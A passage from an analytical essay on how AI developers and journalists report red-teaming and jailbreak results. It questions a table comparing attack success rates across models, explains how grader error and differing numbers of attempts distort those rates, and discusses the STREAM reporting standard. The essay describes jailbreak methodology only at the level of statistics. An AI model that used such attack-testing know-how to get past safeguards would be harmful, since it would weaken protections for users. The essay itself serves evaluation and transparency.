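It is unclear what the 89% measures. If the SPLX scores mentioned earlier (2.4% for security and 13.6% for safety) are the share of attacks that GPT-5 resisted, the attacks succeeded 97.6% and 86.4% of the time. The 89% lies between these rates, so it may be an average of different kinds of failure. With a basic set of instructions, the same calculation gives 56.6% and 42.9%. On this reading, a few lines of text from the business using the model would account for much of the apparent gap with Opus 4.5.

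VentureBeat's figure in the same row for o1, OpenAI's model from the previous year, is 5%, which should have been a warning. If both figures came from the same test, OpenAI's models had become almost 18 times easier to attack in coding. It is far more likely that the tests were different.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first is that the two rates must estimate things that are worth comparing. In the paper's medical analogy, nobody would compare the three-year survival rate on one treatment with the two-year survival rate on another. Adding more patients wouldn't help, because the rates measure different things. VentureBeat's comparison fails this condition because breaking an agent's rules and getting past a model that has no instructions are different events.

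Published research makes similar mistakes. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, a method of attack seemed nearly three times as successful as its rival. But it had 392 responses to choose from for each harmful request, and the rival had one. If each response has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of the 392 will be harmful about 98% of the time. In their own experiment, sending plain requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each succeeded for 83% of the requests, close to the 88% that another study had reported for its best jailbreak. (The two studies used different graders, so this comparison is rough too.)

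The second condition is that each test must measure what it is supposed to. A test can fail this condition if some of its "harmful" requests aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten political requests from a published test against OpenAI's policy. Answering would clearly break the policy in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed.

The grader can cause another. Suppose that attacks really succeed at a rate *a*. The grader recognises a share *t* of the successes, and wrongly counts a share *f* of the failures as successes. On average, the reported rate will be

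reported rate = *t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)

In an example from the paper, attacks on two models both succeed half the time, and the grader is right about 80% of the answers from each, but it reports success rates of 60% for one model and 46% for the other. This can happen if *t* is 90% and *f* is 30% for the first model, while *t* is 76% and *f* is 16% for the second, because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes about each model. So even if SPLX and Gray Swan had used the same attacks, readers would need to know how each decided what counted as a success.

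The same VentureBeat article later gives a better comparison. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate was 4.7% for Opus 4.5, 12.5% for Gemini 3 Pro and 21.9% for GPT-5.1. All three models faced the same test, and GPT-5.1's rate was less than five times that of Opus 4.5. These results support a ranking on that benchmark, provided the grader was about equally accurate for all three models. They don't include a figure for GPT-5, which is a different model from GPT-5.1.

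VentureBeat warns that direct comparison is difficult because the tests differ in attack surfaces, numbers of attempts and success criteria. The warning is right, but many readers will remember the table instead. Opus 4.5 may well have been harder to attack than GPT-5, but the 4.7% and 89% figures are not good evidence that it was, or of how large the difference might be.

### The dispute over the word

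Some of this confusion arises because people who study or practise red teaming disagree about what the term should mean. Feffer and colleagues found that exercises differed in their purpose, in what the testers examined, in the setting (the people, resources and methods) and in the decisions that followed. They also reviewed 104 research papers on red teaming and jailbreaks. In 20 of them, people did the work by hand, in 42 they combined manual work with AI, and the rest used automated searches or attacks on a particular part of a system.

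"Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" calls red teaming a valuable "big-tent idea" for a range of ways to reduce harm, but considers it too vague to base regulation on. It proposes a list of questions for people planning an exercise, covering what to settle before, during and after it. Readers couldn't answer some of these from a system card, such as why the organisers chose one weakness over another, whether the testers' resources match those of a real adversary, what the exercise cost and who is responsible for fixing the problems it reveals.

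CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported after its December 2024 workshop on AI testing that people often use "red-teaming" and "capability elicitation" (testing a system to find out what it can do) interchangeably. Most participants agreed that red teaming involves adversarial methods. CSET adds in a footnote that some red teamers and researchers think it doesn't have to, because the term now also covers safety testing in which nobody imitates an adversary.

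People also disagree about whether red teaming includes fixing the problems it finds. CSET says that red teaming is only meant to measure security, not improve it, while Ganguli and colleagues included fixes in their 2022 definition. A developer that says it red teamed a model "for safety" might mean that it only looked for problems or that it also fixed them. CSET adds that people often hear such a statement as a promise that the model will be safe.

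Practitioners don't agree either. *Organization Matters* draws on interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. One red teamer at a technology company, unlike those at outside testing firms, said his job was to test how both systems and users reacted. Another participant compared red teams to security guards. Some participants attacked a system and then recommended fixes, traditionally the job of a separate "blue team". At a social media company, each member of a four-person team monitored an assigned list of keywords. The sample is small, and more than half of the participants had less than a year's experience, so the study shows how varied the work can be but not how common each kind is.

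Majumdar and colleagues make the best case for a broad meaning. They see red teaming as an exercise in critical thinking, in which a varied group asks what could make a system fail in the real world. In their view, the group should include managers, lawyers and ethicists as well as engineers. It should start before anyone builds the system, by asking whether the problem needs AI, and continue until the system is retired, when old data may still pose a risk. They consider current practice too narrow because developers attack a finished model and overlook failures that come from its users, the software around it or the company's own decisions.

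Some evidence supports keeping at least part of the work open-ended. In all six exercises that Feffer and colleagues compared, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. For example, a biologist allowed only to try jailbreaks might never report that the model gives bad laboratory advice to honest users.

A developer can run every activity that Majumdar and colleagues recommend and still list each one by name, rather than calling them all "red teaming". They themselves distinguish red teaming from other tests, describing it as one part of a wider programme of testing and evaluation and recommending that organisations pair it with other tests. They also use the term broadly for a different purpose than the system cards do. They want developers to question more of their own decisions, and calling a set of stored prompts "red teaming" doesn't achieve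 that.

Using "red teaming" in its broad sense does little harm inside a company, where colleagues can ask what someone means. Customers reading a public claim can't ask, so the broad sense risks giving them the false assurance that OpenAI warned about in its GPT-4 card.

### What reporting standards would require

A developer could spare readers most of the work of identifying which activity a claim refers to by following a reporting standard. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose one for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They developed it in consultation with 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria, and a report can earn full, half or no credit for each.

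Several criteria match the questions above. A developer has to state the exact model version, which safeguards were active, how it tried to get the best performance out of the model, how many times it ran the test and how uncertain the result is. If people or programs graded the answers, the developer has to describe them and say how well they agreed with other graders.

The developer should also say what results would have changed its decision, and whether it set those conditions in advance. It should report any notable disagreement about what the results mean, and how much time its staff had to interpret them before the model came out. The amount of time could matter; Apollo, for example, had three days with Astra.

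All of this has to be in the model report itself. A card that referred readers to an earlier card for its methods, as Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro does, would get no credit for the missing details. A developer can withhold dangerous information without losing credit if it shows the details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and includes that body's statement in the report.

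The standard covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for an honest description of a poor test. The first version is also limited to benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of questions or tasks. McCaslin and colleagues say that many of the criteria would also be useful for red teaming and uplift studies but are not sufficient for either. An appendix gives some preliminary guidance on uplift studies.

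The GPT-5.5 card shows how much this second limit matters. For one biology benchmark, OpenAI reports using 108 questions, explains how it changed them from the published version, and compares the model with 19 PhD scientists with more than a year of laboratory experience. It doesn't give the number of testers, prompts or attempts for its biological red teaming campaigns. Full compliance with STREAM would further improve the description of the benchmark but wouldn't require OpenAI to change its description of the red teaming.

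Readers can't expect older cards to meet the STREAM standard. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares STREAM with three developers' reports from that spring, all published before the standard existed, so any gaps in them show what developers chose to disclose without a checklist rather than a failure to follow one.

A standard for attacks on safeguards would need some criteria that STREAM lacks. The most useful would be the number of attempts per target, the feedback attackers received, the rule for calling a jailbreak severe, and the number of jailbreaks that did not meet it. Chouldechova and colleagues would add the grader's error rates for each model and type of attack, so that readers could tell whether a difference came from the models or the grading. CSET suggests that tests of a model's guardrails should perhaps always include a version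 of the model without them. If attackers succeed 5% of the time with the guardrails and 6% without them, the guardrails contribute very little.
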